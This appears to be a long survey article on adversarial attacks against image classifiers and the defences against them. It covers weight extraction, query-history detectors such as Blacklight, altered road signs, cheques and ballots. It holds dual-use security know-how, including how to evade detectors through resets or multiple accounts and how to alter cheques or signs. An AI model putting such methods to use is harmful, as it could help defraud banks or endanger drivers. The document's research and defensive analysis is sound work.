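The objection is convincing against the general claim that weights can be recovered in polynomial time. It matters less for a small digit reader, because few people would build one from 20 fully connected layers. But even in the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and colleagues had to collect a very large number of folds to deal with a few neurons that were almost always off.

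Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy for neurons that are always on. Such a neuron passes its weighted sum forward unchanged, so the attacker can work out its effect from folds that the next layer makes. The copy then gives the same answers as the original network as long as the neuron stays on.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the same researchers published a complete attack that uses only labels, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). To find each neuron's sign, they replaced the walks along the boundary with a calculation on data the attacker already has. At each fold, they compute the cosine of the angle between the direction of the neuron's weights and the boundary's tilt on either side. This cosine varies more from fold to fold on the side where the neuron is on. On an MNIST network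 with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, using 50 folds for each and no extra queries.

Ito and colleagues then attacked networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Every copy gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. They describe this as the first such attack on deep networks with trained weights. Carlini and colleagues had added a complete demonstration to a later version of their work, but on an artificial network with untrained weights.

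The 98% figure is hard to interpret for real digits because the random inputs look like static, and the attack missed neurons that are off for nearly all of them. Some of those neurons might switch on for real digits, and the copy would then be least reliable on the images the model is meant to classify.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. Shen and colleagues removed that assumption for attacks on raw outputs. They guess that a layer has one neuron, run part of the attack, and increase the guess one by one. If the guess is too high, the weights they recover for the next layer end in zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist, so a guess of 19 for a layer of 16 neurons would give three zeros. They report complete attacks on a range of networks, so keeping the layout secret is weak protection for a service that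 returns raw outputs.

In a working draft from October 2026, Biswas and colleagues combine weight recovery with distillation, which trains one network on another's answers. They keep the weight directions the attack has found and train the rest of the copy on labels. Two CIFAR-10 copies agreed with their originals on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs. They did better than distillation alone on three measures but were far from exact. The recovery stage also read gradients, hidden activations and weights that no customer could see.

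Their draft also tests Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. On the largest artificial network, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. The advantage didn't hold for every network and layer.

### What a real service would change

No attack of this kind appears to have recovered the weights of a deployed vision model. The networks in these experiments were much simpler than a good commercial classifier. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked classified only 52% of its test images correctly, while the best networks exceed 99%.

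All the attacks are designed for fully connected layers, in which every neuron reads every output of the previous layer. Models for digits and signs usually have convolutional layers, but their filters also compute weighted sums, so a convolutional network with ReLUs has kinks too, and the attacks could probably be adapted to it. Attention layers, which many newer vision models use, are a bigger obstacle. They multiply numbers computed from the image by one another, so the output is curved between kinks, and the class boundary no longer consists of flat pieces. Many of these models also use smooth functions instead of ReLUs.

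Image files limit an attacker's precision even against a simple network. They normally store each brightness value in 8 bits, which allows only 256 levels, about 0.004 apart. Bisecting along one pixel therefore ends after eight queries, whereas Chen and colleagues located the boundary to 14 decimal places. An attacker with exact outputs can do better by measuring slopes with coarse steps and calculating where the lines cross. This works only if no other neuron switches within the step, which is less likely in larger networks.

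The attacks also assume that the network accepts any real numbers as input. Ito and colleagues drew their inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, in which only about a third of values fall between 0 and 1. A service that accepts lists of numbers instead of image files might allow such inputs, but an image file can't contain negative pixel values.

Resizing a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels doesn't defend against the attack, just as rescaling pixels doesn't defend a linear model, because both steps are linear. But if the service then rounds the result to 8 bits, it erases the small differences the attack depends on.

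Most services return something between a raw output and a bare label, such as confidence scores. In 2024, Chen and colleagues knew of no attack that recovered a deep network exactly from these scores. In principle, full-precision scores for every class should be nearly as useful as raw outputs, because their log ratios have the same kind of kinks. Rounding the scores to two or three digits would hide most of these kinks.

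Rate limits would not stop the attacks that need fewer queries. At 10 queries a second, the three million queries for the MNIST network in 2020 would take about three and a half days and cost about $300 at Amazon's 2016 price. The label-only attack on the CIFAR-10 network needs far more queries. Each fold requires 3,071 bisections on each side. With 30 queries per bisection, enough for about nine decimal places, that makes 184,000 queries per fold, and the deeper layers can require millions of folds. One million folds would take nearly 600 years at the same rate and cost about $18 million.

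## Defences available to the service provider

### Returning less

The easiest defence is to round the confidence scores or leave them out. This makes the model harder to copy and the images it misclassifies harder to find, but it still misclassifies the same images.

A provider can also add random noise to the scores. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the confidence in "9" from 0.0200 to 0.0203, and that the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. An attacker would have to send the original and the brightened image about 2,200 times each and average the scores before the typical error in the measured difference shrank to the size of the difference itself. Changing many pixels at once produces larger differences, so it needs far fewer repeats. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* treats reporting fewer decimal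 places or adding noise as an easy defence against attacks that rely on scores.

Attacks that use only labels are harder to deter. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran five search attacks on digit and sign networks they had trained. Each attempt aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class and was limited to 100,000 queries. On the sign network, the random-direction attack took a median of 24,829 queries with scores, while fewer than half of the attempts with labels alone succeeded within the limit. On CIFAR-10, the medians were 1,961 with scores and 6,447 with labels alone.

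HopSkipJump, which doesn't use scores, took a median of 3,968 queries on signs and 957 on CIFAR-10. On digits it was the only one of the five attacks to succeed on at least half of the images, with a median of 7,948 queries. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because HopSkipJump had to limit the overall length of the change, while the random-direction attack had to limit the largest change to any pixel. Still, a provider that hides a sign-recognition model's scores can't count on an attacker needing more than a few thousand queries per image.

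Withholding confidence values also makes the service less useful to honest customers. A bank that sends doubtful cheques to a clerk, for example, needs those values to identify them, although values rounded to two digits would probably be enough.

### Hiding the gradient

Some defences make the model's gradient useless to an attacker but leave the model's errors in place. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each new image the label of the most similar stored image. A tiny change to the image normally does not change the label, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

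The linear model that separates 7s from 3s shows why this fails. If a 7 has a score of 2 and the provider multiplies all the weights and the constant by 100, the score becomes 200, and the confidence is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cost is proportional to the gap between the confidence and 1, so the computed gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged.

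Multiplying the scores by 100 does not move the boundary between 7s and 3s. The pixel changes that took the score from 2 to −1.92 now take it from 200 to −192, and the model still classifies the image as a 3. The service also returns the same labels as before, so a substitute model trained on them has weights of ordinary size and a usable gradient.

Defensive distillation has a similar effect on a deep network. The provider trains a first network whose softmax divides the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature. The provider then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's confidence values, and runs it with T = 1. Without the division, the softmax receives scores T times as large as in training.

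Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation on digit-recognition networks on their own machine, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method did badly when they applied it directly to the distilled network, but it succeeded at every temperature when they used an undistilled substitute to craft the examples. Hosseini and colleagues also found that distillation didn't help against transferred examples. They explain that it flattens the network's response to very small changes, whereas a transferred example changes many pixels at once.

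### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training tries to remove the errors themselves. During training, the provider keeps making adversarial examples for the current version of the network and teaches it their correct labels. Hosseini and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

α · ℓ(X, y; θ) + (1 − α) · ℓ(X*, y; θ),

where ℓ is the loss, X a clean image, X* its adversarial version, y the correct label and θ the weights. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the clean images count.

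Papernot and colleagues trained digit networks on their own machine, using adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. They then attacked each network directly, using its own weights, and through a substitute network. The table gives the share of examples that fooled the network.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Attack with the weights | Attack through a substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
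| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The larger training ε cut the success rate of substitute attacks from 38.54% to 1.31% at an attack ε of 0.3, and from 71.25% to 10.30% at 0.4.

When the network was trained against adversarial changes of size ε = 0.15, the attack that used a substitute model succeeded more often than the one that used the network's own gradient. An attacker who has the weights can do everything an outsider can, so the direct attack's lower success rate means that the gradient had become misleading and the network was less robust than it looked. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training against small changes only masks the gradient, while training against larger ones blocks the attack.

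The 1.31% figure comes from an attack that used the same single-step method that had produced the training examples, so it doesn't cover attacks that take many steps or search with queries. The protection also weakened just outside the training range, where raising the attack ε from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the direct success rate from under 1% to almost 30%.

Papernot and colleagues also tried adversarial training on a hosted model. The Google Prediction API didn't let customers generate adversarial examples at each training step, so the researchers added large batches of them at infrequent intervals. This only approximated adversarial training, because the examples soon went out of date as the model changed. The resulting model misread 8.75% of clean digits and, after six rounds of substitute training, 100% of the adversarial ones. This suggests that the provider would have to build the defence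 into its training software, because customers can't easily add it themselves.

Adversarial training can defend a model with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of adversarial example, one with a few heavily changed pixels and one with slight changes to every pixel. The digit networks reached 98.81% and 99.39% on clean images, compared with 99.35% for an ordinary network. The sign networks reached 97.05% and 96.80%, compared with 97.77%. The training gave some resistance to attacks that sent no queries, but adversarial examples made with a substitute model still fooled these networks.

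### An extra class for suspicious images

Hosseini and colleagues added an extra class, NULL, to a digit classifier so that it could label an input invalid instead of choosing one of the ten digits. They trained the network to assign NULL a higher probability the more an image had been altered.

They first trained the network on clean images for one pass and then attacked it, changing one pixel at a time until it made an error. If half of these attacks had succeeded by the time they had changed a given number of pixels, an image with that many altered pixels got a NULL probability p of 0.5. The rest of the confidence was split as follows:

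true class: q(1 − p)

each other class: (1 − q)(1 − p) / (K − 1),

where K is the number of real classes and q is the confidence the network should have in the true class of a clean image. For digits q was 0.9, so at p = 0.5 the network learned to give 0.45 to the true digit, 0.5 to NULL and about 0.006 to each of the other nine digits.

None of the transferred examples fooled the digit network, whether or not the attacker could query it while training the substitute. On signs, the attack success rate was near zero for examples with a few heavily changed pixels and under 10% for those with slight changes everywhere. The sign network usually classified lightly altered images correctly and rejected heavily altered ones, and its errors occurred at intermediate levels of alteration. Accuracy on clean images was 99.46% for digits and 97.37% for signs. Querying the network didn't help the attacker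 much, because it returned NULL for most adversarial queries.

These are the best results against transferred examples in any of the digit and sign tests, but the networks ran on the researchers' own machines and were not tested against other attacks. An attacker using a search method could treat NULL as one more answer to avoid. Every rejection also counts as a success for the defence. That is reasonable for a bank with a clerk who can look at the rejected cheque, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could do so by making it reject everything.

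### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Search attacks send many versions of the same picture, which honest customers rarely do. A query-history defence stores information about past queries and flags new ones that are too similar to them.

Comparing whole images is slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one photograph with a million earlier ones. Their system, Blacklight, reduces each query to a short fingerprint instead:

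1. It rounds the pixel values in steps of 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so most small changes disappear.
2. It writes the pixels out in a row and takes every run of consecutive values, 50 long for digits and 20 for signs. A digit has 784 − 50 + 1 = 735 such runs.
3. It puts each run, together with a secret random value, through a one-way hash function. This turns the run into a number that nobody can feasibly work back from, and any change to the run gives an unrelated number.
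4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint and flags the query if more than 25 of them match those of a stored query.

A single pixel belongs to at most 50 of the 735 runs. If its rounded value changes, about three of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint change, so the two images still match easily.

The table shows how Blacklight did against the five attacks on digits and signs.

| Attack | Queries before detection, digits | Queries before detection, signs | Share of queries flagged, digits | Share of queries flagged, signs |
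| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions, scores | 2 | 2 | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Random directions, labels | 2 | 3 | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| Boundary Attack | 19 | 22 | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| ECO (a search without gradients, scores) | 2 | 2 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 6 | 6 | 98.3% | 98.3% |

When Blacklight refused to answer the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

The share of queries flagged matters because an attacker can open more accounts. Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that colluding users could divide the queries between them. An earlier design, published in 2019, cleared its records after each detection on the assumption that the provider would ban the account. It flagged under 2% of the queries in the same attacks on CIFAR-10, and attackers who kept querying succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. Blacklight compares each query with those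 from all accounts, so dividing an attack between accounts doesn't hide it. Providers hosting copies of the same model would have to share their records to get the same protection.

A fingerprint is 50 numbers of 32 bytes each, or 1,600 bytes. (The paper gives 160, but its total of about 2 GB for a million queries fits the larger figure.) A fingerprint is about twice the size of an MNIST image, so for digits, fingerprints make searches faster but don't save storage. Blacklight searched 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

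The provider can empty the store every day or two to keep it from growing. An attacker could then stop whenever the service rejects a query and continue after the next reset. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack would have needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years if the provider emptied the store daily.

A provider cannot use query history to detect an adversarial example that arrives without any earlier queries. In a substitute attack, the images used to train the substitute are variations on a small starting set, so some are similar enough to detect. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, cite a defence against copying that forced an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. But once the substitute is ready, each adversarial example takes a single query. Li and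 colleagues leave these single-query attacks to adversarial training, which a provider can combine with Blacklight.

### False alarms

Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. For a service that receives a million honest queries a day, a rate of 0.1% gives

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a day.

A HopSkipJump attack of typical length on a sign model would set off about 3,900 real alarms. If that were the only attack that day, four in five alarms would be real. On a day without attacks, every alarm would be false. If the provider only refuses to answer flagged queries, each false alarm denies a customer one answer. Banning accounts could shut out up to 1,000 honest customers a day, which is one reason Li and colleagues prefer refusing queries.

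The rate of 0.1% also depends on legitimate users' pictures being as varied as the images in a test set. An app that resends a picture of a cheque after a lost connection produces an exact match, and a camera approaching a road sign takes many nearly identical pictures of it. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences of legitimate camera stills in one test and 96 of 100 in another.

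Lowering the false alarms by demanding a closer match lets more attack queries through. Hooda and colleagues derive limits on this trade-off, starting with a toy defence that rounds every pixel and flags a query only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier one. If the attacker adds normally distributed noise to each pixel, the highest possible detection rate is

1 − e · (1 − a), with e = 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d.

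Here a is the false-alarm rate, d the number of pixels, β the standard deviation of the noise in rounding steps, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal value is below z. The term e is the chance that at least one pixel moves to a different rounded value. (The paper prints e as (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d, which is the chance that every pixel does. That gives a valid but much looser limit.)

For a digit with 784 pixels and β = 0.15, e is about 0.49. The detection rate is then at most 51% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and allowing 10% false alarms raises that limit only to 56%. Blacklight does far better than the toy model because it needs only half of the fingerprint to match.

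Hooda and colleagues prove a similar limit for a broad class of similarity measures. The limit falls as the attacker's queries spread out and rises as honest images differ more from one another. Their tests of Blacklight and a similar system, PIHA, on large photograph collections confirmed the predicted effect of spreading out queries. They didn't test digits or signs, but the result is discouraging for both because honest images can be so similar. Most of an MNIST image is black background, which is why Blacklight uses longer runs of pixels for digits than for signs, and two photographs of the same kind of sign can look very much alike.

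### Judging a series of queries

Adaptive attackers have defeated Blacklight and other early defences by adjusting their queries to avoid detection. Newer defences therefore track how a whole series of queries develops.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. The queries of a search attack cluster around one image and then around the next, while legitimate queries are scattered. A statistical score picks out groups with unusually strong links, and a neural network then checks the pattern of links to remove false alarms. The system keeps the 20 most suspicious groups in memory, moves the rest to disk and clears everything once a day.

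In tests on digits, the new detection system flagged between 88% and 100% of the queries in six attacks, while Blacklight flagged between 3% and 99%. Adaptive attackers succeeded against the new system at most 10% of the time on digits and 4.08% of the time on average across four datasets. The average false-alarm rate was 0.04%, or 400 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million honest queries daily.

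The average reported for Blacklight is much higher, at 0.77%, but most of that comes from one digit test with a rate of 13%. The mean for the other 23 tests was below 0.1%, in line with the original claim.

Detecting an attack from a series of queries takes longer. The new system needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with five for Blacklight, and it missed some attacks that succeeded within ten. The search that chose among substitutes and fooled Google Cloud Vision with an average of 2.9 queries would probably end before the system had a series to analyse.

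*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) describes a system that first looks for similar queries and then examines the model's confidence scores for them. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores in an attack depend on previous scores. The system applies a standard statistical test for this dependence to groups of at least 15 queries. The provider can run the test even if customers see only labels.

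The defence flagged all 200 attack sequences in the tests and none of the 600 honest ones, which included camera stills and noisy copies of a single image. It used at most about 25 MB of memory, though the sequences were only about 30,000 queries long. The tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Road signs could be harder, because a sign grows steadily larger in the images as a camera approaches it, and the model's confidence may rise steadily too. The defence could mistake an honest series like that for an attack.

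### What providers are known to use

Papernot and colleagues told MetaMind, Amazon and Google about their attacks. At the time, none of the three platforms used defensive distillation or let customers add it.

There is only indirect evidence about whether providers check new queries against a history of earlier ones. A search attack published in 2020 removed Google Cloud Vision's top three labels using, on average, hundreds of similar queries per photograph. A defence like Blacklight would normally have started refusing to answer within the first few queries, so Google was probably not running one on that service. The published rate limits cap the speed of queries but do not compare pictures. A company that offers a hosted model through its own app can add a query history itself, because its servers handle every picture before the model does.

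## Attacks on paper and on road signs

Unlike an attacker who uploads a file, one who alters a cheque or a road sign doesn't control every pixel the model receives, because a camera or scanner takes the picture afterwards.

A sign reader in a car is even less accessible than a hosted model. It gets its images from the car's camera, accepts no outside queries, and shows its answer on the dashboard, if at all. The attacker can design the sign on a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the car's model. Someone with access to a car of the same model could also drive it past the sign, but would learn only one label per drive.

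### From a file to a printed sign

A road sign that is 32 pixels wide in a camera's picture at ten metres is only eight pixels wide at 40 metres. Each pixel then averages an area that filled a 4 by 4 block in the closer picture, so a fine pattern of light and dark largely disappears. A change in angle distorts the pattern, and the weather and time of day change its colours. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera may not register very faint changes. The attacker also can't alter whatever is behind the sign.

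Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with these problems by designing one pattern for many views of a stop sign. They photographed signs at different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial variations in cropping and brightness. They then looked for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x_i + T_i(M · δ)), y*) ].

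The first term penalises large changes, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The mask M is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the changes on the sign. The last term is the average loss over all the views x_i, and it is low when the classifier f gives the chosen wrong answer y*. T_i shifts and distorts the pattern to match the position of the sign in view i.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so a colour that exactly matches one of them adds nothing to the score.

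To decide where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first searched for a pattern that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then searched again, using a mask shaped like graffiti to confine the pattern to those areas.

The researchers trained both of the classifiers they attacked, so they had the weights. They trained one on a set of American signs and the other on GTSRB, after replacing its German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to experiment on. The table shows how often each classifier read the altered stop sign as the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

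| Change to the stop sign | Training data | Still photographs | Video from a moving car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti words | American signs | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | GTSRB | 80% | 87.5% |

The researchers took the still photographs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the videos, they drove towards the sign at no more than 20 miles an hour and used every tenth frame. Some of the attacks succeeded by narrow margins. In one photograph, the classifier trained on American signs gave the speed limit a confidence of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

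The researchers also cut the sign out of each picture by hand, which made the classifiers' task easier. With roughly random crops, the share of pictures classified as the chosen speed limit averaged 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, though they still misclassified 90% and 100% of the pictures, respectively. Eykholt and colleagues left attacks without access to the model's weights as an open question.

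### Finding the sign before reading it

A car has to find a sign in the camera's picture before it can classify the sign. In Nvidia's driving software, as Rodriguez Hervas describes in *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs*, one network detects signs and another, SignNet, identifies their type, covering 300 American and 200 European signs. The experiments with hand-cropped pictures tested only classification.

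Other researchers raised this objection almost at once, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), they showed that the best detectors of the time still found the altered stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their work and that an improved version of their attack could fool one.

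Later tests included a detector, usually the researchers' own. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers printed 30-inch posters and filmed them through the windscreen of a car moving at about ten miles an hour. In frames where the detector found a sign, their classifier gave the chosen wrong answer 95.74% of the time for altered road signs and 56.60% of the time for altered logos.

*DARTS* (2018) describes a similar test, in which printed signs made for one network were shown to another. The success rate exceeded 90% for some signs, but the researchers reported the better of two signs instead of their average. Both networks were used with the same detector, so only the classifier differed.

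In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a supplier of car electronics, used one classifier to design signs meant to fool others. They report that the signs also fooled a production car's own sign reader in drive-by experiments. This showed that such an attack was possible on at least one commercial system, but not how common the weakness was.

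### Thirty tests on four car models

The broadest test so far is in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers tried attacks from the academic literature on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. Some are designed to hide a real sign from the car, and others to make it detect a sign that isn't there.

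Researchers tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, and 28 had no effect. The average success rate across all 30 was 6.67%, so the other two, both on the same car model, must have succeeded every time. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

The average success rate of 6.67% comes entirely from one of the four car models; the other three were never fooled. An attacker who knew which combination worked on that model could rely on it. The attack is therefore a poor way to fool traffic in general, but it is still a threat to cars of that model.

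The earlier average of 51.6% came mainly from models that researchers could run themselves, while the signs shown to the commercial cars had to transfer to unknown models. The thirty tests also can't represent all cars on the road, because many of the tests used the same car, sign or attack.

### Signs that stay in memory

The researchers identified another possible reason for the low success rate, which they call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore fails if the system detects the sign even once as the car approaches, while a false sign may need to fool the system only once.

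Suppose that the system checks for a sign at n moments during the approach. Let p_i be the probability that the attack hides a real sign at moment i, and q_i the probability that a false sign fools the system at that moment. If the results are independent,

P(real sign hidden throughout) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

P(false sign detected at least once) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_n).

An attack that hides a sign with 90% probability at each of ten moments has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of hiding it at all ten. A false sign that works with only 10% probability at each moment has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of working at least once. The hiding attack is therefore only about half as likely to succeed on the road, even though it is nine times as likely to work in a single picture.

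The same arithmetic makes older results look weaker. In one of Eykholt and colleagues' tests, the abstract stickers fooled the classifier in 84.8% of video frames. At that rate, an attack would succeed in all of ten independent frames only 19% of the time. In their photographs with the GTSRB classifier, the attack failed at three of the 15 positions, and at two of those the classifier correctly read "stop". One such reading during an approach could be enough for a car with this kind of memory to register the sign.

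Successive pictures aren't independent, though. They show nearly the same view in the same light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If all ten pictures always gave the same result, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%, as in a single picture. If successive results only tend to agree, the probabilities lie between these figures and the ones for independent pictures.

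Differences between distances have the opposite effect. If an attack always hides a sign at nine distances and never at the tenth, its average success rate is 90%, but a car that remembers signs would still detect the sign on every drive. Similarly, a false sign that always works at one distance out of ten and never at the others has an average of 10% but fools such a car on every drive. An accurate success rate averaged over all distances can therefore be very misleading.

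The formulas also assume that a single detection is enough. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a vote over several frames before acting. If the system in the example needed two detections out of ten to accept a sign, then in the independent case the hiding attack would have a 74% chance of success and the false sign 26%. An outsider normally doesn't know what rule a manufacturer uses.

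Memory can't explain all of the failures. One of the four car models doesn't remember signs in this way, yet none of the attacks fooled it, and the only model they did fool does have such a memory. On the car without memory, the attacks must have failed in the individual pictures too, and poor transfer is the more obvious explanation for that.

### A false speed limit

There doesn't appear to be a published rebuttal of the four-car result. But *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer road test with a much higher success rate. Its attacks tried to make cars detect false signs, which is easier when a car remembers the signs it has detected.

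DiffSign uses a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. It adjusts the picture until a substitute model detects a particular sign in it, while another model, which measures how well a picture matches a text, steers it away from obvious features such as the word "STOP". The result is meant to pass for a logo or street art. The attacker could put it on a billboard or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

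Ma and colleagues tested their patterns on two cars from leading brands, on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either straight ahead or at the side of the road. They drove past ten times in each scenario while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because a leftover sign would have looked like another success. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign.

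Better transfer is probably part of the reason. Ma and colleagues compared DiffSign with an older attack in simulated scenes. The older attack caused its own substitute detector to report a stop sign 98.6% of the time, but its success rate on seven other detectors was only 0.5% to 20.4%. DiffSign's success rate on the seven detectors it hadn't been designed on ranged from 42.0% to 100%. A printed DiffSign stop sign was detected in only 47.8% of frames at night, but at that rate the chance of at least one detection in ten independent frames is more than 99%.

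A car that shows a false sign won't necessarily act on it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where the DiffSign pattern made the car stop in all ten runs and the older attacks never did. The car detected one of the older patterns, but only when it was too close to react.

How well the patterns are disguised is also debatable. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, but only 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life. In another test, the researchers removed the text from a stop sign's description but kept its other features. The detector still identified a stop sign 82% of the time, while only 19% of people did. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from the tolerance that lets a detector recognise a dirty or damaged sign.

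The two road tests don't contradict each other. Ma and colleagues tested a newer attack on only two cars, using only false signs. They withheld the brands, so readers can't tell whether either car resembled the four in the earlier test. Their result shows that some current systems are easy to fool with a false sign, but it isn't evidence that attackers have become better at hiding real ones.

### Cheques in black and white

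Cheque readers commonly convert an image to pure black and white before reading it. If the cut-off is halfway between black and white, the conversion undoes most of the changes that Papernot and colleagues made to digits, because at their ε of 0.3 only pixels that were already grey can cross it.

Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, therefore flipped a few pixels between black and white. Their attack needs the model's confidence scores. It sends copies of the image, each with one pixel flipped, keeps the change that most lowers the correct answer's score, and repeats. To save queries, it first tries pixels next to the last one it changed and pixels that had a large effect in the previous round. It flips only pixels on the edges of strokes, where changes are harder to notice.

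On black-and-white MNIST images, a simpler version of the attack that could flip any pixel fooled a local network on 80% of the digits by flipping at most seven of the 784 pixels. Cheques are harder to attack because they give the amount twice, in figures and in words. Separate models read the two, and the system flags the cheque if they disagree, so the attacker has to make both models give the same wrong amount.

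Balkanski and colleagues first reduced both models' confidence in the true amount. They then took the lower of the two models' scores for each wrong amount, chose the amount for which this was highest, and pushed both models towards it. The attacker can't pick the most profitable amount with this method, because the software returns scores only for its most likely readings.

The cheque-reading software was licensed from companies that supply most of the major American banks, which makes this the closest test to a handwriting reader in real use. The attack made the software misread 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). It read one cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the figures and the words. Among the successes in which both models were at least 50% confident, the attack reversed about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words on average. It used 1,615 queries for the figures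 and 8,757 for the words.

The researchers sent those 10,000 or so queries to software they had licensed, which returned confidence scores. A criminal with only a bank's app might have to submit a deposit for every query and would be unlikely to see any scores. The attack is more realistic for someone who can get the same software, work out the changes in private and then submit a single picture.

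The altered cheques were also image files. Each image was about 1,000 pixels wide, so one pixel on a six-inch cheque would be about 0.15 mm across. A forger would have to print marks that small accurately, and the camera would have to reproduce them in the right places. Balkanski and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by feeding the banking app a file instead of a photo from the phone's camera, which they say is easy on Android. No published attack appears to have fooled a deployed cheque reader with marks on paper.

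### Printing and scanning

Experiments on other printed material suggest that attacks are much harder on paper than in image files. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), small changes to an image file made Tesseract, an open-source text reader, read a word as its opposite. But changes strong enough to survive scanning were generally too strong for Tesseract to tolerate. Balkanski and colleagues later found that reversing one pixel made Tesseract read about half of 100 short words as other English words, though again only in image files.

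In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) printed and scanned attacks on American ballots, on which voters fill in a small bubble beside a candidate's name. In their scenario, an attacker has broken into the company that prints the ballots and adds a faint pattern to one candidate's bubble. The bubble looks empty to the voter, but the pattern is meant to make the counting machine read it as filled in.

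Reading ballots is simpler than reading digits because there are only two answers, and an attacker can reuse one pattern on every ballot. Even so, ordinary printing and scanning drastically weakened the attacks. Some still worked well enough on some models to change the result of a close race where many voters left the question blank. For example, if 2,000 voters left it blank, a pattern that worked 5% of the time would add 100 votes.

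Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of model and attacked them using the models' weights. They didn't test any manufacturer's voting machine. They consider access to such details realistic for future machines because version 2.0 of the American voluntary guidelines for voting systems requires manufacturers to publish how their machines classify a mark. At the time, no manufacturer had a machine certified to that version.
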